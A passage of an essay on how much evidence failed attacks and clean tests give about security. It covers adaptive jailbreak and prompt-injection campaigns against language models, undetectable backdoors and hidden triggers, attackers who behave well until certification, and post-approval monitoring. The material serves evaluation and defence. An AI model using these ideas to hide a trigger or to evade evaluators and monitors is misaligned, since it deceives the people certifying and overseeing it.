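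That average is a poor guide to the next attempt. Suppose an attacker spends 519 attempts learning how a system responds, with no chance of breaking it, and then makes one attempt with a 50% chance of success. There is a 50% chance that all 520 attempts fail, and by then the attacker may know enough to make the 521st nearly certain to succeed. An attack that nobody tried adds nothing to the sum, however well it would have worked. Some attackers also hold back a working method until testing is over.

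### When failures bring success closer

How the hazard changes during a run of failures depends on why the attempts fail. If an attacker tries all 10,000 codes on a door with a four-digit code, one after another, the first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 9,000 failures, only 1,000 codes are left, so the next guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/9,000, or 1 in 3,000. That bound is correct for the average chance across the past guesses, but it is too low by a factor of three for the next guess. An attacker who guessed at random and forgot every guess would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

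This assumes that one of the codes is certain to open the door. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out what happens when the searcher isn't sure. In its example, there is an 80 per cent chance that a letter is in one of a desk's eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the eighth has risen from 10 to 33 per cent, while the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 80 to 33 per cent.

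Suppose there is only an even chance that some code will open the door, because the owner may have disconnected the keypad. By the same formula, 9,000 failures raise the chance that the next guess works from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 11,000, which gives the attacker a reason to try it. The same failures also lower the chance that the search will ever succeed from 50 to 9 per cent, which can reassure the owner.

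The hazard rises much faster if a failed attempt reveals which part of it was right. If the keypad checks the digits one by one and shows when each is correct, the attacker needs at most ten tries per digit and opens the door within 40 tries. Trying a fixed list of 40 codes would open it 0.4 per cent of the time. In the slowest case, the attacker has found three digits after 30 failures, and the next guess has at least a one-in-ten chance of success. Someone who knew only the number of failures and assumed the guesses were blind would put that chance at 1 in 9,970.

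CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes a real flaw of this kind in a standard for connecting devices to home routers. The router asked for an eight-digit PIN, but an attacker could find out when the first half was correct. This reduced the search from 100 million possible PINs to at most 11,000 attempts, 10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second, because the last digit is a checksum. Many routers also had no proper lockout after repeated failures. After 10,000 failed attempts on such a router, an attacker searching this way would have been at most 1,000 tries from success.

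### When the survivors are the strong ones

A long run of failures can also mean that the system is one of the strong ones. Suppose that half of a large group of systems are weak and the other half are strong. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a weak system and a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a strong one. The attempts are independent, and nobody learns anything from them. The first attempt on a randomly chosen system has about a 1 in 200 chance of success. After 500 attempts on each system, only 0.7 per cent of the weak ones are still unbroken, compared with 95 per cent of the strong ones. Nearly all the survivors are therefore strong, and the next attempt on a survivor has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of success.

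No system has become stronger. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, notes that people sometimes see this as a paradox, and explains it by the growing share of strong members. An owner with a single system can reason the same way by treating the two halves as the probabilities of each kind before the test. Laplace's rule comes from such a mixture, one that gives every possible success rate equal weight.

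The same pattern appears in attacks on language models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from many independent automated attempts to get several models to answer 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance of success per attempt was constant. Across all prompts, new successes became rarer because the easy prompts were broken early and a few very hard ones remained. For most of the models, the share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts eventually shrank in proportion to k^−b, where b is a constant for each model. The average chance that the next attempt breaks a surviving prompt is then about b/k, so it halves whenever the number of attempts doubles.

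Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception. The attacker broke it on every prompt within the budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average down. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the spread of success rates across prompts to forecast how many more prompts a longer attack would succeed on. A tester whose attacks have all failed has no such spread to use.

A falling hazard is good news for an owner only if attackers aren't also improving. If they are, the two effects work against each other, and the count of failures doesn't show which is stronger.

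### Fifteen attempts against the same model

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measured both effects with language models as attackers and defenders. In each of its 21 scenarios, the defender has a task and the attacker controls part of the defender's input. In one, the defender decides whether to accept a research paper and the attacker writes the author's rebuttal. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose input includes a previous user's password. A program checks whether the defender has done the forbidden thing.

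Each campaign lasted up to 15 attempts. The attacker saw its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 campaigns in total. After the first attempt, the success rate was 0 per cent against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1 per cent against Gemini. After 15 attempts, it was 7.9 per cent against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini.

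The counts at different cut-offs give the hazard:

| Attempt | Campaigns without a success so far | New successes | Approximate hazard per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 942 | 32 | 1.7% |
| 4–5 | 910 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6–10 | 897 | 37 | 0.8% |
| 11–15 | 860 | 23 | 0.5% |

The hazard rises about fivefold after the first reply, probably because the attacker learns from it, and later declines. The decline probably comes from mixing easy and hard scenarios, since 30 of 45 campaigns succeeded in the easiest one and none did in six others. Attackers were still succeeding when the test ended at the limit of 15, which Jain and colleagues chose to save computing costs. The zeros also depend on the scoring. In one of the six unbroken scenarios, a broader check that also searched refusals and quoted text counted 24 successes, although some may only have repeated text the attacker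 supplied.

More attempts give an attacker more chances even without learning, so a higher success rate after fifteen attempts than after one does not prove that learning matters. GPT-5.4 withstood the first attempt in all 315 campaigns, which puts the zero-failure bound at 0.95 per cent. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed in 13 per cent of campaigns, which is more than the 9.5 per cent observed.

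Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, with 15 attempts per campaign. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 campaigns, while those without this history succeeded in none of 36. A tester who saw only the second group's results would have counted about 540 failed attempts, slightly more than a run of AdvBench contains, and could have reported a success rate below 0.6 per cent per attempt. Even at that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed in only 8 per cent of campaigns, compared with 36 per cent for the attackers who could see their history.

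The control was small, and two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Skill mattered as well as memory, since Opus had 11 of the successes in 18 campaigns and GPT-5.4 had the other two in 18.

### A campaign is one trial

The bound for adaptive attempts needs no independence, so a hundred linked failures in a campaign exclude a 3 per cent chance of success at every step. But few owners will care about that claim, because early steps often serve mainly to gather information. Owners want to know how often a whole campaign succeeds, and for that question a campaign is a single trial, which is how Kaur counts it. Repeating the trial means starting again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Singh likewise treats a whole episode as the trial and does not count the correlated actions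 within it as extra trials.

The bound depends heavily on whether we count probes or campaigns. Twenty failed campaigns of 100 probes each contain 2,000 failed probes in total, for which the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the success rate per probe. The upper bound on the success rate per campaign is 14 per cent, if the twenty campaigns were independent. After only one failed campaign it is 95 per cent, so the count alone establishes almost nothing.

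A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the attackers are good enough. Kaur imagines a team that would break a weak model 90 per cent of the time and a strong one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is weak fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to shift the odds as much between a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and a model that does so half as often. The 90 and 10 per cent are illustrations, and testers have to measure the 90 per cent in particular on a model they know to be weak.

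A campaign's success rate also depends on its length. In the benchmark, the rate was 5.1 per cent after five attempts and 11.4 per cent after fifteen, so a bound from short campaigns does not apply to longer ones.

### Patching against the test

Defenders can also learn from earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember them, the attacker succeeded in 17 of 54 campaigns, down from 31. The attacker succeeded in only 8 when they also rewrote the defending model's instructions to suit a continuing conversation.

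A record of failed attacks can mislead when defenders learn between tests. Developers usually repair the weaknesses that testers find and then run the same tests again. If a developer blocks all 520 prompts in a public test, the next run will show 520 failed attacks, although the system is as weak as before against every other prompt. In terms of the bound, the repeated prompts had no chance of success given what the developer already knew, so their failure doesn't rule out any level of weakness to other prompts.

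A developer can do this without meaning to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with a simulated data analyst. Analysts usually keep back a *holdout set* to check their predictions on. The experiment used 20,000 records, half of them as the holdout set. Each record had 10,000 attributes of noise and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. The analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined them into a predictor. The predictor scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, which was no longer a valid check because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

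Dwork and colleagues also give a way to calculate how much a hidden test can reveal before it loses its value. If a developer has received k yes-or-no answers about the test, those answers can lead to at most 2^k different versions of the system. The chance that a bad version passes by luck grows by at most the same factor. Suppose testers want less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a system that breaks on 1 per cent of attempts. They need 299 independent attempts if the developer has received no answers, and 988 are enough if the developer has received ten. If they hand over the full list of results for 520 attempts, the factor is 2^520, which makes the guarantee worthless.

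Their remedy is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. If the results on the two halves of the data are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns a figure with random noise added. In the experiment this prevented the false 63 per cent. Organisers of a security test could follow the same principle by telling developers as little as possible about the hidden attacks.

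A hidden test still consists of fixed attacks. The AI security researcher Andy Zou argues in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such tests give a false sense of security even to developers who do well on them. Zou was introducing a rival public red-teaming platform, but the benchmark's results support the argument. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked against one model, the attacks succeeded in 67 per cent of replays against the same model but only 12 per cent of replays against the others. A collection of attacks on an older product can therefore miss most of the attacks that would work on a new one. Many machine-learning defences have also passed fixed tests and then failed against attacks designed for them.

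Testing a patch therefore requires a new campaign against the patched system. Jain and colleagues tried this with a paragraph that told the defending model to distrust later additions if they contradicted the original material. When the attacker could adapt to the new instruction, successes in six scenarios fell from 110 of 270 campaigns to 70. In two scenarios where the attacker pretends to have authority, they fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. The coding assistant gave away the previous user's password in 18 of 45 campaigns both with and without the paragraph.

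## Do the results carry over to a different or later attacker?

Past failed attacks are weak evidence about a system that has since been patched, and they can be just as weak when the system stays the same but the attackers change. The bounds so far apply to the testers' attacks. To apply them to anyone else's, the system's owner needs some reason to think those attacks are similar to the testers'.

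### Failures at the wrong door

Suppose a website has a login page and a forgotten administration page that needs no password. Testers make 10,000 attempts on the login page, and all fail. Attackers use the administration page and get in every time. Another million failed attempts on the login page would not make the testers' success rate of 0 per cent a better estimate of the attackers' 100 per cent. The testers' results still support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the success rate, but only for attempts on the login page.

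A bound on the success rate can carry over if the owner assumes a limit on how far the attackers' choices differ from the testers'. Suppose each kind of attack works equally well for both groups, and no kind is more than c times as common among attackers as among testers. The attackers' success rate is then at most c times the testers', because each group's success rate is the sum, over all kinds of attack, of the kind's share times its chance of success. After 520 failures the bound for testers is 0.57 per cent, so with c = 10 the bound for attackers is 5.7 per cent. With c = 174 it reaches 100 per cent and no longer rules out any success rate.

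If attackers use a kind of attack that the testers never tried, no value of c is large enough. The owner then has to add the share of future attacks that are of untested kinds to the bound. If one future attack in five is of an untested kind, the bound cannot be lower than 20 per cent, however many tests there were.

According to Kaur, a test result supports conclusions about real use only if the test is large enough, its inputs resemble those the system will receive, and passing reflects a real property of the system rather than a learned ability to pass. A larger sample helps only with the first condition.

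The same problem arises without any attacker. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow and whose buyer lives where it snows constantly. Let ε be the share of test drives with snow, δ the share of the buyer's drives with snow, and L the difference in average harm between snowy and other drives, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random test drives, any method of estimating the buyer's risk must have an average error of at least

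(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either a safe car or one that fails only in snow. The reason is that the two cars behave identically until a test drive happens to include snow. If that is one test drive in 10,000, every drive by the buyer is snowy, and the faulty car always crashes in snow, then 520 test drives leave an error of at least 0.24. The minimum falls to about 0.01 after 30,000 drives, by which time the testers have very probably met snow.

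### The average attack and the best one

An attacker who can choose will not use a typical attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters for one automated attack on language models. The attack has adjustable settings, and they tried 36 combinations of them on the same 100 harmful requests, against three small models:

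| Model | Average over 36 settings | Best single setting | Requests that at least one setting broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

On Mistral 7B, 15 of the 36 settings had no successes. A tester who had tried only those 15 would have counted 1,500 failed attempts and, using the rule of three, put the success rate below 0.2 per cent. An attacker using the best setting would have succeeded on 81 of 100 requests.

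The last column is less striking than it looks because the attacker gets 36 tries at every request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 36 independent tries at the average rate would have broken about 62 per cent of the requests, more than the 43 per cent observed. The gap between the average and the best setting doesn't have this problem, because both count one try per request.

The two figures measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that only a threat model can define, by specifying what attackers want, what counts as success and the conditions they work under. A rate for single tries estimates a different quantity from a rate for the best of several tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare confusing the two to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by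 three-year survival.

If attackers choose at random, an owner can use the average. If they know which attack works best, the owner needs the maximum, which a record of only failed attacks limits much less. If testers divide N failed attempts equally among 36 settings and the attacker always uses one of them, c is 36, and the bound is the same as for N/36 attempts. The bound for adaptive sequences in the last section also limits only an average. Even the best attack that testers find sets only a minimum for what attackers can achieve, because somebody may know a better one.

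### A hidden trigger

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a system accepts one secret 64-bit input and rejects all others. A trillion random tries would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of finding that input among the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) possibilities, but an attacker who knows it needs only one try.

The rule of three puts the success rate after those trillion failures below 3 in a trillion, which is correct for random inputs. But the failures are practically no evidence about whether the trigger exists. All trillion attempts would fail on a system without a trigger, and on a system with one they would all fail 99.999995 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. If the owner put the chance of a secret trigger at one in a thousand before the test, it is still one in a thousand afterwards.

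Adapting doesn't help the tester either, because this system responds in the same way to every wrong input, unlike the router that confirmed half of its PIN. Srivastava proves a general version, in which someone places the triggers at random so that any given input has a chance ε of being one, and the system behaves normally on every input that isn't a trigger. The chance of finding a trigger in m tries is then at most mε, however the tester chooses the inputs.

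A programmer who read the code might notice a comparison with a stored number. The example therefore supports letting testers look inside a system, but in some cases even that may not be enough.

### Backdoors that tests cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a machine-learning model can contain a *backdoor* that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will detect. The backdoor allows anyone with a secret key to change the model's output by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their forms, such as different last digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank would not find the backdoor by checking the model's accuracy.

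The proof uses *digital signatures*. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the key-holder decides the output. Otherwise the model gives the same output as the original model. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, so detecting the backdoor from the model's inputs and outputs alone is at least as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

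The theorem covers any model, but it rests on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and they are all one needs to build digital signatures. Nobody has proved that they exist, although most of cryptography depends on them.
- The tester has limited computing power. The time available may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the signature, which excludes trying every possible signature.
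- The tester can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. This is *black-box* access.
- Whoever supplies the model is malicious, and the model's inputs are long enough to hold a signature.

"Undetectable" here means that the tester's advantage over guessing, when trying to tell the two models apart, is negligible but not exactly zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that seeing other people's triggers does not help someone who lacks the key make a new one. If the bank caught a dishonest applicant, it could block that form but would be no closer to recognising the next one.

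The black-box theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who inspects the model, because the model contains the signature check. The 2022 paper has separate proofs for *white-box* testers, who see everything inside the model, but these proofs cover only certain networks with one hidden layer. They also need stronger assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

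*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Under these conditions, the honest and backdoored models are statistically so similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Honest models have such inputs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 white-box designs is weak because someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key-holder.

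These theorems show that such models can exist but don't estimate how common they are. They also require a lot of control over how the model is made. An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data may be unable to produce such a model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those labels is enough to teach the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and someone whose attacks have all failed doesn't have any.

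A model's owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper gives the example of a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the owner picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The owner repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. The program never adds x and y directly, so a fault tied to that pair has no effect. The paper's methods work only when the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear function. Where they do work, the owner's confidence comes from a proof about the method and doesn't depend on any count of failed attacks.

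### An attacker who waits for the certificate

An attacker doesn't need a cryptographic trigger if testing has a visible end. Singh gives the example of cars with defeat devices, which met emission limits during tests but exceeded them on the road. He considers an attacker who can interfere with a system both during and after testing, perhaps an outsider with access to its inputs. The attacker does nothing until the evaluator issues a certificate, then interferes.

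Singh proves that the attacker can then cause an expected number of extra harmful events of at least

H(v − p)(1 − g)

H is the number of times the system will run without inspection after certification. The chance of a harmful event on each run is v if the attacker is active and p if nobody is attacking, where v > p. The evaluator may wrongly refuse a certificate with probability at most g, so a system that nobody is attacking gets one with probability at least 1 − g.

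In the proof, the attacker does nothing at first, so the evaluator sees what an unattacked system would show, and the probability of a certificate is also at least 1 − g. After that, each of the H runs adds v − p harmful events on average.

Suppose a certificate allows 1,000 runs, the chance of harm is 30 per cent with an active attacker and 1 per cent without, and the evaluator certifies unattacked systems at least 95 per cent of the time. The attacker can then cause at least 1,000 × 0.29 × 0.95, or about 276, extra harmful events. Running a million tests instead of 520 would not change this figure, nor would using a more refined statistical test. Refusing every certificate would prevent the harm, but then g would be 1 and nobody could use the system.

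The certificate's statistical guarantee is true for the test period, because the rate of harm was low then, but it does not apply to periods the test did not cover. In simulations with robots and software agents, Singh found that attackers who waited could cause many more harmful events after certification than would have occurred without them.

### Keeping watch after approval

The theorem applies only if the attacker imitates an unattacked system completely. Matching its average rate of harm is not enough if the evaluator can see other differences, such as in the order of events. The attacker also has to know when the certificate is issued. Keeping the date secret could help, but Singh notes that people can usually see when a system goes into use.

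The remaining conditions are easier for an owner to change: the certificate is irrevocable, nobody inspects later runs, and the attacker keeps access. If the owner removes the attacker's access after approval, v falls towards p and the extra harm disappears. If the owner keeps inspecting runs and can withdraw approval, the attacker can still cause harm, but only until there is enough evidence to withdraw it.

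Singh also proves a limit for this last case. His monitor works like the gambler in the previous section, but this gambler bets that harmful events are more frequent than a reference rate, and spreads the stake over many possible higher rates. The system stops permanently once the money has grown by a set factor. If that factor is 20, an unattacked system whose rate of harm is no higher than the reference rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

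With this monitor, the extra harm grows roughly with the square root of H, rather than in proportion to H as it does without monitoring. In the example above, with the reference rate set at 1 per cent, Singh's formula gives a limit of about 133 extra harmful events in 1,000 runs, compared with the 276 an attacker could cause without monitoring. For 100,000 runs, the figures are about 1,400 and 27,550.

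In a trial with software agents, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current state. Monitoring reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, but it stopped most of the systems early, so they carried out only 12.21 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell by a much smaller proportion, from 0.50 to 0.31. The method also depends on honest records and on harm that builds up over many events, so it offers little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

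### When the results do carry over

A record of failed attacks is easiest to transfer when the testers could do everything the attacker can do, and did it at least as well. The attacker's campaign then has no better chance of success than one of theirs, so the bound from their failed campaigns applies to it too. After 59 independent campaigns without a success, that bound is just under 5 per cent per campaign.

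This comparison has to include skill, access, knowledge, time and money. An owner can easily give testers better access than attackers have by sharing the source code or the model's weights. It is harder to match the time of an attacker who is willing to work for years. Extra access may make up for some of the difference, but I don't know of any formula for how much. The testers must also know everything relevant that the attacker knows. Even highly skilled testers fail this condition if the system has a hidden trigger that only the attacker knows. For that risk, an owner has to rely on other evidence, such as who built the system and who could have changed it.

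The results also carry over only if the system and its use stay the same. If a program that only answers questions has withstood every attack, that record would not carry over if the owner later let it send payments, since attackers would then have new goals and new ways to achieve them. Owners can make a count of failed attacks more informative by limiting what attackers can reach. If outsiders can use only the login page, and the owner has checked that no other page is exposed, 10,000 failed attempts on that page are much better evidence than they were in the first example.

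Some attackers are also predictable. Criminals who try the same list of stolen passwords on thousands of websites will probably use a similar list next month, so c is close to 1 and last month's failures are a fair guide. An attacker who studies a single target may use a method that nobody has recorded. Over longer periods, even good testers fall behind because later attackers can use tools and methods that did not exist during the tests. For example, the mechanic's failure to pick the Bramah lock in 1817 was poor evidence about whether Hobbs could pick it in 1851.

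## How much confidence does clean testing of software give?

Software developers can attack their own products far more often than anyone could attack a lock. The usual method is *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer produces inputs, often by making random changes to a few sample files, feeds each one to the software and checks for crashes. Many crashes happen because the software reads or writes memory it should not touch, and attackers can sometimes use that kind of error to take control of the machine. By 2018, Google's fuzzing service was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects (Böhme, *STADS*, 2018).

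At that scale, zero-failure bounds become very small, but testers have had little guidance on how to use them. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain afterwards. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

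### Behaviours seen only once

Marcel Böhme proposed treating fuzzing as ecologists treat a survey of insects in a rainforest. Nobody catches every species, but the catch gives some idea of how many are missing. There is probably little left to find with those traps if almost every insect caught belongs to a species that has turned up many times, and a lot if many species have turned up only once. In fuzzing, each input counts as one insect, and its species is what the program did with it, such as the path the program took through its code and whether it crashed, so a crash that nobody has seen yet is an undiscovered species.

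Let n be the number of inputs so far, and f₁ the number of species that exactly one input has shown. The *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input shows something new, is then approximately

f₁/n

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*. If an input picked at random from the n had come last, it would have shown something new only if no other input belonged to its species, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs. The algebra gives the same answer. A species that turns up with probability p on each input has probability np(1 − p)^(n−1) of turning up exactly once in n inputs. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the species is absent from the first n − 1 inputs and appears on the nth. The sum over all species is the discovery probability, and the estimate doesn't require knowing how many species there are.

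Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to decode images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been taken by only one input each, so the estimated discovery probability was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the estimate to about 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes. By the end of the week, AFL had tried 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths and no crashes.

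AFL's display would have been a poor guide to when to stop. It shows the time since the last new path. After 12 hours that time was 18 minutes, and after 24 hours it was 31 seconds, although new paths had become much rarer. A related estimate, of how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach, was also unsteady at first. The figures from the first 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, and the figures from the whole week imply about 5,410.

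Suppose a campaign runs a billion inputs without a crash, and 20 paths have appeared exactly once. The discovery probability is 20 in a billion, or one in 50 million. The chance that the next input causes a crash should be no higher, because any crash would be new. Another billion inputs should show at most about 20 new behaviours on average, and some of those could be crashes.

If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives an even smaller upper bound on the crash rate, 3 in a billion. The Good–Turing estimate is still useful because it measures how much the fuzzer has left to find. The rule of three gives the same 3 in a billion whether the fuzzer is finding new paths every minute or found its last one days ago.

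### Inputs the fuzzer would never make

Both figures describe further inputs from the same fuzzer, starting from the same sample files. Böhme states that the statistics hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. As with the secret 64-bit input, a kind of file that the fuzzer almost never makes could crash the program every time, and the estimate would hardly change.

They also cover only errors that the tester's tools can recognise. Böhme's campaign used a detector for memory errors. An input that gives a user somebody else's privileges might not trigger that detector, so the fuzzer could produce a successful attack and record it as a failure.

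In 1992 the computer scientist John Rushby raised a more basic objection. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load, but a program may handle one input correctly and fail on the next. Böhme replies that modern estimators do not assume smoothness. That is correct, since the argument for f₁/n needs only repeated sampling from the same source. But Rushby's objection still applies when someone extends the result to inputs from a different source, as an owner worried about attackers must.

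*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic. It argues that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, that provides "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities that remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish were in both. This method is hard to apply to fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the finds are not independent. This is a good argument against estimating the number of flaws, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that inputs like the fuzzer's rarely cause a crash.

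*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) points out that the number of bugs found may also level off because the fuzzer is stuck in one region of the program rather than because the bugs have run out.

### Fuzzers that learn

AFL and most other modern fuzzers are *greybox* fuzzers. They observe which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and modify those to create new inputs. Their attempts are therefore adaptive, and the chance of hitting a particular bug can rise during the campaign.

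Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with a certain four-byte code. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at once has one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash with each input. But if the program checks the bytes in order, and each correct byte leads to new code, a greybox fuzzer can keep every file that gets one byte further. If it always changes the next byte, it needs only about 1,000 inputs on average. Once it has three correct bytes, the next input has one chance in 256 of causing the crash, however many earlier inputs failed.

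Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls to the permitted level may need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. They propose estimators that correct for the bias.

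The estimate can also be too high. Testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach many new pieces at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first input reaches 23 pieces of code, each seen once, so f₁/n, which is supposed to be a probability, equals 23. The paper instead counts the inputs that reach at least one such piece, and that count can never exceed n. On eight benchmark programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous size. A tester using the old estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time. The theory assumes a fuzzer that doesn't adapt, though the paper also reports smaller errors in greybox tests.

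### Why repairs help so slowly

Developers fix the bugs they find, so testing makes a program better as well as better understood. The improvement is slow, however, because some bugs are far rarer than others.

Suppose a bug makes a random test fail with probability ε, and developers repair it the first time it appears. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−εt), so it contributes εe^(−εt) on average to the failure rate of the next test. A common bug contributes little because it has almost certainly gone by then. A very rare one contributes little because it almost never causes a failure. The contribution is largest when ε is 1/t, and then equals 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. If the program started with N bugs, its average failure rate after t tests is therefore at most

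N/(et)

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) published this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. For a program that started with 1,000 bugs, the failure rate after a million tests is at most about one in 2,700. The true rate will usually be lower, because it reaches the bound only if every bug is exactly as rare as in the worst case.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that large systems nevertheless tend to follow the same 1/t pattern. Suppose the bugs are spread evenly over the scales of rarity, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The density of bugs at rate ε is then k/ε for some constant k. Adding up their contributions gives

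∫ (k/ε) × εe^(−εt) dε = k ∫ e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t

Doubling the amount of testing only halves the failure rate. After t tests, most bugs with rates well above 1/t are gone, but nearly all the rarer ones remain.

Brady and colleagues derive the pattern by an analogy with thermodynamics and drop several terms that they expect to be small, so their result is less certain than the upper bound. But it has good empirical support. A study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found roughly this spread of bugs over several powers of ten, although the most common bugs thinned out faster. In practice, a developer who wants a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures has to test it for at least about that long. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit for programs that had never failed, and this result extends it to programs whose developers have found and repaired hundreds of bugs.

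The same law explains why further bugs take more and more effort to find. If new bugs appear at a rate of k/t, the total found grows as k times the logarithm of t, and every doubling of the effort adds the same number, about 0.69k. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found this pattern in more than four years of computer time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated extra machines by speeding up the recorded campaigns. With 512 simulated machines, it took less than a minute to find crashes that had taken one machine almost six hours. But finding a few more vulnerabilities in the same time took many times as many machines.

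Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then rents a hundred times as many and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more in a month. This is a good reason to trust a clean record against attackers who use the defender's method on a somewhat larger scale, but not against an attacker with a better method.

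### The defender has to find nearly everything

The 1/t law describes the bugs that remain after one kind of testing. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a testing team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that the next tester often finds several important bugs quickly. The new tester tries different things, and so readily triggers bugs that the first team's tests rarely triggered.

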